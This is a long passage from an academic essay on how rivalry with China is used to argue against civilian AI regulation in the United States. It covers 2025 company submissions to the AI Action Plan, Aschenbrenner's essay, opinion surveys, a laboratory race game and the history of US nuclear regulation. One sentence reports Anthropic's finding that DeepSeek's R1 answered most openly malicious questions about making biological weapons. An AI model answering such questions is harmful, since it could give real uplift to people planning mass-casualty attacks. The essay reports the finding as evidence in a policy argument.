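In February 2025 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy invited comments on a national AI Action Plan. *How Tech and Civil Society Are Nudging Trump on AI Policy* (Lima-Strong, 2025) quotes a senior official at the office calling the plan a "first step in securing and advancing American AI dominance". Administration officials had already made clear that beating China was a major priority, according to Axios' *How tech is weighing in on Trump 2.0's AI stance* (2025). NITRD, a federal computing research office that helped run the consultation, later published 10,068 responses. Companies were writing for readers who already believed in the rivalry with China, so they had more need to link their requests to it than to argue for it.

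In its submission, OpenAI (2025) warned of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030". It then listed China's advantages, two of which came from rules in democratic countries. It argued that state AI laws are easier to enforce against American companies than against Chinese ones, so they hold back only American companies. It said copyright limits on training data would have the same effect, because Chinese developers would probably ignore them.

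OpenAI's main proposal was a voluntary partnership between AI companies and the federal government, which the Commerce Department would oversee. Members would share information about their models and receive threat intelligence, along with protection from state rules on frontier model security. In its submission, OpenAI counted 781 state AI bills that year and cited California's SB 1047, a safety bill that the governor had vetoed in 2024, as an example of an unwelcome rule. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that preemption would require an act of Congress. Fortune (2025) pointed out that OpenAI had been calling loudly for AI legislation a year or two before.

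The copyright request relied even more on rivalry. American law permits some copying without the owner's consent under a doctrine called fair use, and OpenAI wanted the government to defend its application to AI training. Otherwise, it wrote, "the race for AI is effectively over". OpenAI was also a defendant in copyright suits over its training data, so the argument about China served its direct commercial interest. It also proposed special zones for AI infrastructure, with exemptions from environmental review that could include a national-security waiver. In one fifteen-page document, OpenAI thus cited rivalry as a reason to limit the power of state legislatures, copyright courts and environmental regulators over AI. It also wanted strict controls on chip exports to China to continue.

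Anthropic (2025), another frontier developer, also began with American dominance, but it combined talk of rivalry with warnings about AI's dangers. It reported that its model Claude 3.7 Sonnet had become better at supporting some aspects of biological weapons development. It added that R1, a free model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, had answered most of Anthropic's test questions about making such weapons, even when they were openly malicious. Anthropic therefore asked the government to keep the AI Safety Institute, a testing body in the Commerce Department, and to develop national-security tests for powerful models. It wrote that developers should have to test for critical national-security risks if evidence showed that AI systems posed them.

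Anthropic used a security argument to call for compulsory testing, which would be a civilian restraint if Congress or a civilian regulator imposed it. Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan* compared the tactic to hiding a dog's pill in peanut butter. Anthropic's other requests fit the rivalry with China more directly. It asked for controls on the H20, a chip that Nvidia made for the Chinese market, and a reduction in the number of advanced chips that buyers in many countries could order without a licence. It also asked for faster permits for power plants and data centres, to provide 50 gigawatts of new power for AI by 2027.

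Google asked for preemption of what it called a "chaotic patchwork" of state rules on frontier AI, and for policies to preserve access to training data. It favoured export controls that protected national security but let American firms sell AI services abroad.

| Company | Wanted less of | Wanted to keep or strengthen |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | State rules on frontier models, copyright limits on training, environmental review | Chip controls on China |
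| Anthropic | Permit delays for energy and data centres | Government testing, chip controls, security at AI companies |
| Google | State rules on frontier models, limits on training data | Export controls, if they left room for sales abroad |

Preempting state AI laws need not leave AI unregulated. In a separate policy paper, *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America*, Google suggests a federal regulatory organization for frontier AI. It limits national-security concerns to the most advanced models and would leave ordinary chatbots to existing law, amended where necessary.

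Other respondents made different arguments. Hugging Face, which hosts freely available models, argued in *AI Policy @🤗* (2025) that open models and open science make AI more efficient and secure. The Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that large developers support, presented its work in *FMF Response* (2025) as managing risks to national security and public safety.

The companies' requests fit their business interests at least as well as they fit any theory of the danger. OpenAI needed training data, and Google had foreign customers. Anthropic buys chips but does not sell them, so stricter export controls would do its business little harm and might hold back Chinese competitors. This does not show that the companies were insincere about China. But all three accepted the framing of a rivalry and asked for different things, so the framing alone does not explain what they wanted.

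### Aschenbrenner's essay and the race narrative

Scientists and technical organizations tend to describe AI as a threat to humanity. Most of the technical texts that Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells coded do so, including three statements from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists. The statements call for international governance. Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay *Situational Awareness* (June 2024) is one of the exceptions, which Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells class as threat-based securitization on behalf of the United States and the "free world".

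The essay contains every part of a securitizing move. Aschenbrenner had worked at OpenAI, which gave him some authority on the subject. The referent object is the United States, as leader of the free world. The threat is that China, or another adversary, will steal the key models just as AI begins to improve itself very quickly. He expects this within a few years, which makes the matter urgent. The exceptional measure is a government-led effort to build superintelligence, which he calls "The Project" and compares to the Manhattan Project. "Superintelligence is a matter of national security," he writes, and "America must lead." He had founded an AI investment firm, and Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells caution that this may have influenced his views.

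"National security" appears 31 times in the essay and "humanity" six, according to the Effective Altruism Forum post that criticized it on macrosecuritization grounds. Of seven uses of "existential", only one clearly refers to the danger AI poses to humanity, while three describe a race with China. These counts are a crude guide, since the essay also has a chapter on keeping superintelligent systems under control, and an author can discuss a danger to everyone without using the word "humanity".

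The post's more serious objection is that Aschenbrenner's reasoning is circular. He rejects a pause in AI development because of the race with China, but he also treats the national project as necessary because he thinks a pause is not a real option. He gives little independent reason to think that a pause or a joint international project would fail.

Aschenbrenner would probably reply that a lead is itself a safety measure. If the United States were a year or two ahead, he argues, it could take an extra six months to make its systems safe, which it could not do with a lead of a month or two. The critic doubts that officials would ever use the lead this way. The Manhattan Project continued after Germany's bomb programme had failed, and during the Cold War American officials feared a "missile gap" that did not exist. A government whose policy is built around staying ahead may find it hard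 to decide that it is far enough ahead to stop.

Another question is whether there is a race at all. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh challenges the usual account in *The Most Dangerous Fiction: The Rhetoric and Reality of the AI Race* (2025). Abiri's *Mutually Assured Deregulation* lists the paper among works that dispute the arms-race narrative and its assumption that one side's gain must be the other's loss, but sets that dispute aside.

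A Copenhagen School analyst can also leave open whether the race is real, but the answer matters for civilian regulation. If China is not racing, a six-month delay from a safety rule would give China little advantage, and rivalry is a much weaker argument for preemption. Even a real commercial contest would not establish that the two states are racing towards superintelligence, as Aschenbrenner's argument requires.

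American leaders have kept using this language. Rendall and colleagues quote Trump as declaring "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which the *New York Times* reported in September 2026. A month earlier, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called for "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". His phrase combines the two requests OpenAI made the year before, for fewer restraints at home and more on China.

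### From words to policy

Repetition is ambiguous evidence. A president might keep saying that the country must win because everyone agrees and the phrase is popular, or because he is still trying to persuade Congress.

Timing is not much better evidence of influence. In November 2024, five months after Aschenbrenner's essay, the congressional advisory commission on China proposed an AI Manhattan Project. The essay may have influenced the commissioners. They may also have reached the idea independently, since their job was to study the rivalry and the Manhattan Project is the obvious American precedent. A historian would need drafts, correspondence or interviews to distinguish these possibilities.

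Companies sometimes claim that their submissions influenced policy. Anthropic's *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* said that many of the plan's recommendations reflected the company's submission. The overlap may be real, but the government received more than 10,000 responses, and almost any plan would resemble some of them. The administration also wanted more data centres and faster federal adoption of AI before anyone submitted a response.

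The government did not always grant requests that companies justified by competition with China. In March 2025, OpenAI asked it to revise the diffusion rule on chip exports but keep the rule's three tiers of countries, and Anthropic asked for the rule to limit unlicensed orders more strictly. Both companies said the United States needed these measures to stay ahead of China. Two months later, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule. The officials who made that decision also wanted the United States to beat China, so they could agree with the companies about the threat and still reject a rule that both wanted to keep.

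## What surveys and experiments show about voters and legislators

A securitizing move succeeds only if its audience accepts it. Speeches and submissions mostly record the move, so to study the reaction researchers have to survey people, or show different people different messages and compare what they do next. For civilian regulation, the argument that most needs testing is that the United States cannot risk restraining AI while it competes with China.

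### An arms-race message and its effect

Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, tested messages about this competition on 2,000 American adults. All of them read that leading analysts believed an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. About a quarter read nothing more and served as the control group. The others read one of three additions:

- The nationalist message argued for investing much more in AI to stay ahead of China. It quoted a leaked memo that compared China's efforts to the Manhattan Project.
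- The war-risk message warned that both countries might rush to deploy military AI that they could not understand or control. It quoted Elon Musk on the danger of a third world war.
- The common-humanity message gave the same warning in the same words, but quoted the physicist Stephen Hawking on AI's dangers to civilization and its potential for good.

Participants then rated their agreement with two statements on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree). One was that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if this made the arms race worse. The other was that it should work hard to cooperate with China, for example on common safety standards, even if it had to give up some advantages.

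| Message | Agreed with military investment | Mean score | Agreed with cooperation | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (control) | 49% | 0.62 | 49% | 0.55 |
| Nationalist | 48% | 0.54 | 46% | 0.44 |
| War risk | 46% | 0.43 | 50% | 0.61 |
| Common humanity | 50% | 0.61 | 51% | 0.60 |

The percentages come from *Appendix B* of the survey report, and the means can be calculated from them by excluding people who answered "I don't know". The nationalist message did not increase support for military AI. Zhang and Dafoe treat only the war-risk message as an exception to the general lack of effect, reporting that it reduced agreement with military investment by 27%.

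The 27% figure is easy to misread, because the share of people who agreed fell by only three percentage points. Strong agreement fell more, from 23% to 18%, and disagreement rose from 14% to 20%. The mean score fell by 0.19, or about 31% of the control group's score, so the 27% may be a relative fall in the mean after some statistical adjustment. *Appendix C* has tables on missing answers for this experiment but none for the estimate, so its exact basis is uncertain. The report's *Executive summary* gives a better sense of the effect's size when it says the message "slightly decreases" support.

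The nationalist message may have had little effect because everyone, including the control group, had just read about an arms race with China. A control group that read nothing about China would have allowed a cleaner comparison. The war-risk effect may also be fragile. The common-humanity message contained the same warning and had no clear effect, so either the quotation mattered a great deal or chance played a part. The experiment tested three messages on two statements, which gave six opportunities for an effect to appear by chance.

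Answers to the two statements were almost uncorrelated (−0.05), so people who wanted more military investment were about as likely as anyone else to want cooperation. This suggests that people don't see rivalry and restraint as opposites, though neither statement was about civilian regulation of American companies.

### Emails to state legislators

Legislators are a more important audience than the public for most rules, but they are harder to study. For an experiment reported in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting* (2023), Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff worked with an AI think tank to email about 7,300 state legislative offices in late 2021.

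The researchers randomly assigned six versions of the email. Some told a story, some gave expert information, and the control emails gave only background on the think tank. The versions also emphasized either technological competition or the ethical implications of AI. Schiff and Schiff explain that one story was about growing competition between the United States and China, and another was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition. The researchers measured whether anyone in the office clicked on a link, or registered for or attended a webinar.

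Stories raised engagement by 34% over the control emails, and expert information raised it by 28%. These are relative increases, so if 100 of every 1,000 offices had responded to a control email, about 134 of every 1,000 would have responded to a story. The competition and ethics emails were equally effective, among both Republicans and Democrats. If legislators were especially responsive to rivalry with China, one would expect more of them to engage with a story about it than with one about a wrongful arrest.

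But a click shows only that someone in the office, perhaps an aide, was curious, not how the legislator would vote. A legislator might read about China to rebut the argument, or attend a webinar on facial recognition and later vote against restricting it. The emails offered information and did not ask anyone to choose between a safety rule and an American lead in AI. State legislators also have no responsibility for national defence, so members of Congress might respond differently. And the experiment predated the release of ChatGPT and the October 2022 chip controls, so few offices would have heard the argument about China as often as they have since.

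Which legislators responded may matter more for later campaigns. Legislators engaged more in legislatures with more staff and longer sessions, and in states that had not yet passed any AI law. Advocates of either frame therefore have a chance to reach legislators whose views are not yet settled.

### What voters choose when China is in the question

Change Research, an American polling company, surveyed 2,702 registered voters between 3 and 7 April 2026. Swartz reports in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* that a majority preferred stricter regulation even when the question said it could give China the lead. Republicans were more opposed to regulation than Democrats or independents, but even on those terms more of them favoured it than opposed it.

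The company had found much the same in March 2025, when it surveyed 2,299 registered voters. In that survey, a majority chose stricter rules even if they might make American companies less competitive globally. A majority also wanted to maintain America's lead and slow down China's AI development.

These results count against the idea that voters have accepted what Abiri calls the Regulation Sacrifice. The April question even included the most disputable premise of that sacrifice, that rules might make the country lose its lead in AI. But the question described the loss as only potential, and such a loss is abstract. Voters might answer differently if a president told them that China would use the lead to disable American power stations.

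The AI Policy Institute, an advocacy body, gives more detailed figures in *The AI Safety Majority* (2026). It surveyed 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June 2026, using online panels whose members volunteer to answer surveys, and weighted the results to resemble the electorate. It reports a margin of error of 4.2 percentage points. For most of the policy questions, respondents had to choose between two approaches.

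| First option | Chose it | Second option | Chose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory safety and security standards | 78% | No regulation | 8% |
| Mandatory safety and security standards | 66% | Ban on more powerful AI | 21% |
| Ban on more powerful AI | 63% | No regulation | 17% |
| Required government review of models | 65% | Voluntary review | 22% |
| Government-led standards | 62% | Company-led standards | 24% |

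The first result, 78% to 8%, is so lopsided partly because of the alternative the institute offered. The mandatory standards covered bioweapons and AI that evades human control, while the no-regulation option left users responsible for anything illegal. In the institute's questions about local data centres, support for a ban fell from 57% to 38% when the alternative was data centres with AI rules rather than without them. A question that set mandatory standards against an American lead over China would probably have produced a closer result.

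Describing a measure as a matter of national security did not clearly make it more popular. Federal national-security testing of the most capable models had 59% support, while mandatory safety testing before release had 71%. Republicans supported national-security testing more than Democrats did, by 65% to 56%, but 72% of each party supported safety testing. The questions may have differed in other ways, so this is only weak evidence about the label's effect.

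The institute also asked who should make the rules. Only 16% of voters, and 20% of Republicans, supported a complete bar on state AI rules. Half wanted states to be free to regulate until there is a federal law, and another 20% wanted states to keep that freedom even if one passes. These results are unfavorable for companies that want preemption in order to compete with China. But the largest group might accept preemption if Congress passed its own rules at the same time.

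### Why people want both a lead and strict rules

Surveys that ask only about leadership give a different impression. In spring 2025, the research organization RAND asked 2,000 Americans how important it was for the United States to be the world leader in AI development and use, on a scale from 0 ("unimportant") to 10 ("critical to U.S. national interest") (*Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds*, 2025). About 37% answered 10, and 72% answered 6 or higher. When RAND asked how concerned they would be if China became the leader, 72% again answered 6 or higher. RAND concluded that the public broadly agreed with the White House that AI was a race the country had to win.

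Pew Research Center's more recent survey, *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), suggests weaker enthusiasm. Of 3,488 adults surveyed in late June, 43% said it was extremely or very important for the United States to be "the world's leader in developing artificial intelligence", 34% said it was somewhat important, and 22% said it was not too important or not at all important. Support for American leadership is therefore either 43% or 77%, depending on whether "somewhat important" counts as support. Pew's scale differs from RAND's, so the two surveys can't show whether opinion changed between them.

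Neither question mentioned a downside of leading, which is one reason the results are compatible with majorities for strict rules. People who rate American leadership at 8 out of 10 may rate safety at 9, but a pollster would have to ask them to choose between the two to find out. Like the legislator in the earlier illustration, a voter can weigh rivalry heavily and still support a rule, as long as the hazard seems serious enough or the rule seems likely to reduce the lead only slightly.

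Voters may also direct the two demands at different targets. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 72% of Republicans supported controls on exporting AI to adversaries, and the same share supported mandatory testing before release. Someone who holds both views would use export controls to restrain China and testing to restrain American companies. OpenAI's 2025 submission combined strict controls on China with fewer rules at home, but many voters apparently see no need to reduce domestic rules.

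The age patterns fit this explanation. Pew found that 26% of adults under 30 and 56% of those aged 65 and over thought American leadership was extremely or very important. In the AI Policy Institute survey, 41% of voters under 35 and 73% of those aged 65 and over were more concerned than excited about AI. Older Americans as a group therefore care more about leadership and worry more about AI, although separate surveys cannot show that the same individuals hold both views. The differences between men and women don't fit the pattern, because men care more about leadership than women do but fewer of them are worried about AI.

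Which country people think is ahead in AI also matters for the argument from rivalry. Pew Research Center found that 36% of adults thought China was more advanced in AI, 12% thought the United States was, 18% thought they were about equal, and 33% were unsure. The belief that China is ahead is common in a country where other polls find that majorities support stricter rules.

It is less clear how much these majorities constrain politicians. Many people who support an AI rule may never change their vote because of it. The AI Policy Institute found that 74% of voters expected AI to become a more important political issue, but this prediction is weak evidence of what they will do. A president could also promise strict rules while asking people to let him act outside ordinary procedure.

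### Other countries and other audiences

The American polls might reflect one country's politics or the wording of particular questions. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) reports a *conjoint experiment*, a method that depends less on a single wording. Participants choose between hypothetical options whose features vary at random, which lets researchers estimate each feature's effect. In December 2025, 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States compared proposals for regulating AI. Each proposal favoured either innovation or safety, gave authority to either governments or technology firms, and worked at either the national or international level.

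People chose proposals that favoured safety about 56% of the time and those that favoured innovation about 44% of the time. This 12-percentage-point difference was roughly four times the effect of either of the other features. Americans had one of the strongest preferences for safety. The estimate for China was in the same direction but was not statistically significant (p = 0.072).

The experiment covered AI in the workplace, policing and warfare, and people's preference for safety was similar in all three. Warfare is where one would most expect security concerns to make people abandon caution. However, the experiment does not test the argument from rivalry itself, because a proposal for "innovation" is much less alarming than a warning that an enemy is about to overtake the country.

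Chinese participants preferred national to international regulation, Americans had no clear preference, and people in the other five countries preferred international regulation. International rules therefore had the least appeal in the two countries whose agreement would matter most for jointly slowing frontier AI.

Lundgren and Tallberg also compared elites, defined as people with high education, high incomes and managerial or professional jobs, with everyone else. Elites favoured safety over innovation less strongly than others did, and favoured government over company authority more strongly. If officials resemble them, a government might be more willing than its voters to trade safety for speed and to take charge of AI. But this definition covers well-paid professionals in general, so the results may not apply to defence ministers. The experiment that emailed legislative offices reached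 actual decision-makers but measured only their attention. There is still little evidence on how the small circles that the Copenhagen School has in mind respond to an argument about China.

People who fear AI do not always support restraint either. In *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries, including the United States, China and Taiwan, in January 2026. People who saw AI as risky were more supportive of military AI, though the researchers had expected them to be less so. They suggest that some people may see a dangerous technology as one their own side needs. In Lundgren and Tallberg's data, people who saw AI as risky were also more supportive of regulating it. A campaign about the hazards of AI might therefore increase demand for both civilian rules and military AI. Both findings are correlations, so they do not show that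 a campaign would have this effect.

Singer (2024), in the doctoral thesis *Public Opinion and National Security*, used surveys and natural experiments in the United Kingdom, Taiwan and Israel and found that people became more willing to bear economic costs when they faced technological competition with an adversary. This makes the weak result of the nationalist message less conclusive. It doesn't settle whether such rivalry would help or hinder regulation, since a government could cite national security to justify the cost of either AI subsidies or a safety rule.

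None of the three experiments on political messages and rules randomized a national-security frame and then measured support for restricting civilian AI. Zhang and Dafoe randomized a message about rivalry but measured support for military investment and cooperation. Schiff and Schiff randomized a competition frame but measured clicks and webinar attendance. Lundgren and Tallberg measured support for regulation, but all participants read balanced introductions to AI's benefits and risks. A direct test might warn one group about China and another about AI-assisted attacks, tell a third group nothing, and ask all three about the same licensing bill. Running it on both legislators and voters would show whether the two audiences differ.

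### A race in the laboratory

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) studied what people do in a race instead of what they say about one. They recruited participants online to play companies developing a technology, and analysed the choices of 338 people. Participants competed in pairs for at least five rounds, after which each further round had a 20% chance of being the last.

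In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development without knowing the other's choice. Safe moved a player forward by one step and Unsafe by 1.5. Unsafe also paid more immediately:

| Own choice | Payoff if rival chose Safe | Payoff if rival chose Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

The player who had gone further won a prize of 100, and tied players shared it. A winner or tied player then risked a setback that would wipe out all earnings from the game. The probability of a setback was

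q = p<sub>max</sub> × (number of Unsafe choices ÷ number of rounds)

The researchers set p<sub>max</sub> at 10%, 60% or 90% for different pairs. With a maximum of 60%, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in six of nine rounds would have a 40% chance of losing everything.

Over nine rounds, the average length, two players who always chose Safe would each earn 59, including half the prize. Two who always chose Unsafe would each earn 68 if they avoided a setback, but with p<sub>max</sub> at 60%, their expected earnings would be only about 27 each. Both players would do better if both chose Safe, but a single Unsafe choice is enough to beat a rival who always chooses Safe. The game is a reasonable small model of the fear that each side will speed up because it expects the other to.

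Before collecting data, the researchers predicted that participants would play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and that general attitudes to risk would help explain their choices. The results supported neither prediction, and many participants chose Unsafe even at 90%.

The findings about rivalry came from analyses the researchers had not planned in advance. The clearest finding was that participants tended to follow their opponent. When the two players were level and a participant had just chosen Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe next were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe as if the opponent had chosen Safe.

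The evidence for the finding in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, those further behind were more likely to switch to Unsafe. This result was barely significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another that left out each player's first choice (p = 0.113). When participants had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival, the estimated relationship was reversed, with those further ahead more likely to choose Unsafe again. The data therefore don't support a claim as strong as "Falling behind drives unsafe development." Fernández Domingos and Han also warn against treating the associations as causal.

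The game is even weaker evidence about states. Every participant faced a rival, so the experiment cannot show how people would have behaved without one. A setback harmed only the player who had taken the risk, whereas the usual reason for regulating AI is that accidents and misuse harm other people. The players also had no legislature, regulator or court, and no way to negotiate a binding limit. A government deciding whether to pass a safety law includes many people with different interests, most of whom will not personally win a prize.

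The tendency to follow a rival is the finding most likely to apply to governments, since officials do justify speed by pointing to what another country is doing. In the game, people were also more likely to move back to Safe after a rival had played Safe, which suggests that visible restraint can encourage more restraint. But players knew exactly what their rival had chosen in the previous round, whereas governments see much less of each other's AI programmes, so their reactions may depend on intelligence estimates that turn out to be wrong.

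## Nuclear technology and civilian oversight in the United States

Experiments can show only how people react to a rival over a few minutes, but the history of nuclear technology is long enough to show what happens to laws and agencies over decades. Few technologies have had a stronger claim to be a matter of survival. The United States built the atomic bomb in secret during World War II and then spent more than forty years in a nuclear rivalry with the Soviet Union.

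### The army's bill and its replacement

In October 1945, two months after the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, President Truman urged Congress to pass the May-Johnson bill quickly. The War Department had written the first draft. According to the Nuclear Museum, the bill would have given the government, and possibly the military, complete control over the development of atomic energy. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, testified for it alongside the science administrators Vannevar Bush and James Conant. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* recounts their argument that only government control could prevent the misuse of atomic power. J. Robert Oppenheimer and Enrico Fermi found the bill acceptable, but many of the project's other scientists did not.

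Those scientists objected to military control of research and wanted to exchange information freely again now that the war was over. Several legislators joined them, and Truman withdrew his support, according to the Department of Energy. In December, Senator Brien McMahon introduced a bill that gave atomic energy to a civilian commission. Groves thought it too weak on security and objected to letting civilians keep the bombs. Congress passed it anyway, and Truman signed it on 1 August 1946.

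Legislators, the army's audience, accepted that atomic energy was too dangerous for private ownership but refused to let soldiers run it. The scientists, whose main aims were research and openness, did not get everything they wanted either. Last-minute changes to McMahon's bill added heavy penalties for spreading nuclear secrets, as The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946* explains.

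### Civilian control with military priorities

The U.S. Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) through the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*. The president appointed its five members and the Senate confirmed them. The AEC owned all fissionable material, such as plutonium, and almost every plant that could make it in quantity. It also built atomic bombs, paid for research and set safety standards. The Act's aims included public welfare, free competition and world peace, but Congress ranked them all below "the paramount objective of assuring the common defense and security".

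The armed forces kept a good deal of influence. The AEC had to keep a Military Liaison Committee fully informed about its work on weapons. If the committee objected, the Secretary of War or the Secretary of the Navy could take the dispute to the president. The head of the AEC's weapons division had to be a member of the armed forces.

Civilian control also weakened without a major change in the law. The Act let the president order the AEC to deliver weapons to the military. Under Truman, the AEC kept almost the entire stockpile because officials feared the military might use the bombs too soon. From Eisenhower's presidency onward, the military held nearly all the weapons, although The President and the Bomb notes that only the president could authorize their use. The Paris School emphasizes this kind of change, in which administrative decisions move authority without a new emergency.

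Congress kept an important role. The Act created the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, with nine senators and nine representatives, and sent it every bill on atomic energy. The AEC had to keep the committee "fully and currently informed". Before licensing any commercial use of atomic energy, the AEC had to report on the likely effects and wait until Congress had been in session for 90 days, which gave legislators time to forbid the use. Courts could review the AEC's decisions under the same general statute that applied to other agencies.

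Nuclear decisions had stayed with Congress, but most legislators knew little about them because the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy deliberated largely in secret. They had to rely on the committee's 18 members, who often wanted faster nuclear development than the Atomic Energy Commission did.

The Act also created a category of secret information called *Restricted Data*, which covered all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material, or using that material to generate power, except what the AEC decided was safe to publish. Officials normally have to classify a document before it becomes secret. On the usual reading of the Act, however, Restricted Data is secret from the moment it exists, even if a private citizen works it out alone, so lawyers call it "born secret". In 1979, the government obtained an injunction to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing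 an article about the hydrogen bomb that its writer had compiled from public sources. The government dropped the case after similar material appeared elsewhere, and the courts never settled whether the rule was constitutional. In the 1970s, officials also used secrecy orders against some cryptographic research.

Restricted Data included information about generating power, so the secrecy rule kept it from industry as well as from spies. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010) reports that companies told the Joint Committee in 1953 that they could make progress only if the government eased access to data. For the first eight years, security controls slowed commercial reactors while the government built bombs as fast as it could. High costs and immature technology would have slowed the reactors even without those controls.

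### The race to build reactors

The rivalry with the Soviet Union soon became a reason to speed up commercial nuclear power. In 1953, AEC commissioner Thomas Murray warned of a "nuclear power race" and said that countries short of energy would move towards the Soviet Union if it won. The United States had no immediate need for nuclear electricity. Walker and Wellock conclude that Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 mostly to maintain American leadership and prestige and to show that the atom had peaceful uses.

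The 1954 Act opened technical data and reactors to private companies. It also gave the AEC three jobs: making weapons, promoting nuclear power, and protecting the public from its hazards. The AEC offered companies research in its laboratories, subsidies, and free loans of nuclear fuel for seven years. It wanted rules that protected the public without discouraging investment. Commissioner Willard Libby said in 1955 that the great danger was that "unnecessary regulation" would kill the technology at birth.

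Many legislators thought the AEC was moving too slowly. In 1956, Senator Albert Gore and Representative Chet Holifield proposed that it build six reactors of different designs. Their supporters argued that the United States was falling behind Britain and the Soviet Union, but they sought to speed up the work through an ordinary bill, without transferring power to the president. The bill narrowly failed.

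The pressure for results affected a safety decision that year. A group of utilities had applied to build a fast breeder reactor, which makes more nuclear fuel than it uses, within 30 miles of both Detroit and Toledo. The AEC's panel of outside experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, said there was too little information to be sure the reactor could run there without danger to the public. The AEC refused to give the panel's report to the governor of Michigan, and offered it to the Joint Committee only if members kept it confidential. In August the AEC granted a conditional construction permit by three votes to one. Commissioner Harold Vance acknowledged that it would not ordinarily grant a permit before it was satisfied about safety, but said that waiting might delay a very important programme.

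After the AEC weakened its own safety check, Congress added others. Senator Clinton Anderson, who chaired the Joint Committee, got three reforms into the Price-Anderson Act of 1957: a legal basis for the expert panel, publication of the panel's reports on licences, and a mandatory public hearing on every reactor application. The AEC disliked the reforms but accepted them because the Act also provided $500 million of government accident insurance per reactor, on top of $60 million from private insurers. Companies had threatened to stop work without the government insurance. The breeder reactor near Detroit later opened, and part of its fuel melted in 1966, though it did not release dangerous amounts of radiation.

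### The WASH-740 update

Before Congress approved the insurance, the Joint Committee asked the AEC how bad a reactor accident could be. Scientists at Brookhaven National Laboratory answered in a 1957 report known as WASH-740. In their worst case, an accident would kill 3,400 people, injure 43,000 and cause $7 billion of property damage. They put the probability at between one in 100,000 and one in a billion per reactor each year, but this was an educated guess.

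The insurance programme was due to expire in 1967, so the AEC asked Brookhaven for an update in 1964. Reactors had become larger and held more radioactive material. According to J. Samuel Walker's history *Containing the Atom*, the scientists assumed that a core melted, the safety systems failed, and the containment building had a large hole. They estimated that such an accident would cause $17 billion of damage and could contaminate an area as large as Pennsylvania. One early estimate reached 45,000 deaths, but they decided not to include casualty figures.

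The AEC hoped that a low probability would make these results less alarming. It hired a company to analyse 1,500 reactor-years of operation, and the company was 95% certain that the chance of a catastrophe was at most one in 500 per reactor-year. A simple calculation gives the same figure. If p is the yearly chance of a catastrophe, the chance of having none in 1,500 reactor-years is

(1 − p)<sup>1500</sup>

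This equals 5% when p is about 0.002, or one in 500. The company's experts believed the real risk was lower, but 1,500 reactor-years were too few to show it.

If the update assumed that safety systems worked, the damage outside a plant would look too small to justify government insurance. If it assumed that they failed, opponents of nuclear power could quote the results. The AEC especially feared the coal industry, which was campaigning against subsidies for nuclear power. Nuclear industry representatives who saw the drafts wanted the results withheld.

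In June 1965, the AEC told the Joint Committee in a two-page letter that a major accident had become less likely but that the damage could be "substantially more" than in the 1957 study, without saying how much more. One commissioner persuaded a trade journal not to mention the update. Another told David Pesonen, who had campaigned against a reactor in California, that no new report existed.

In Walker's account, the AEC withheld the update for commercial and political reasons. It wanted to protect the growth of nuclear power and renew the insurance. National security probably contributed only indirectly, because rivalry with the Soviet Union was one of the main reasons Congress had told the AEC to promote reactors. An agency with the same two duties in a country without a foreign rival might well have withheld it too.

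### Fallout and the test ban

Nuclear testing was harder to hide because American, Soviet and British tests in the atmosphere spread radioactive fallout far from the test sites. Scientists disagreed publicly about how dangerous the fallout was. In 1958, the chemist Linus Pauling gave the United Nations a petition against testing signed by more than 9,000 scientists. In St. Louis, volunteers collected baby teeth for researchers to measure the strontium-90 in them.

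In August 1963, the United States, the Soviet Union and the United Kingdom signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which prohibited nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. The US Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19. Public pressure contributed to the treaty, as did the Cuban missile crisis, which had frightened both superpowers the year before. The treaty still allowed underground tests because the governments had failed to agree on inspections for them. The United States carried out most of its more than 1,000 nuclear tests after signing. The treaty greatly reduced fallout but did much less to slow the development of weapons.

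The fallout debate also strengthened the regulation of civilian reactors. Expert bodies lowered their recommended limits on radiation exposure, and the AEC adopted the new limits in 1961. The limit for workers fell from about 15 rem a year to an average of 5 (a rem measures radiation's biological effect). Walker and Wellock write that the first widespread objections to planned reactors followed the debate. Protests helped stop one reactor in New York City and another at Bodega Bay, California, near the San Andreas fault. The AEC's own regulatory staff also opposed the Bodega Bay site. Fear of the military technology had made people more suspicious of civilian reactors and more willing to demand rules for them.

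### States, courts and the end of the AEC

In 1969, Minnesota required a new reactor to keep its radioactive releases to about 3% of the AEC's limit. A federal appeals court ruled in 1971 that federal law preempted the state's regulation of reactor radiation. By then, the AEC had proposed its own design objectives, which would in effect cut permissible releases by a factor of about 100, to reassure the public and weaken its critics' case. Although Minnesota lost in court, pressure from the state and from dissenting scientists may have helped produce a stricter federal standard.

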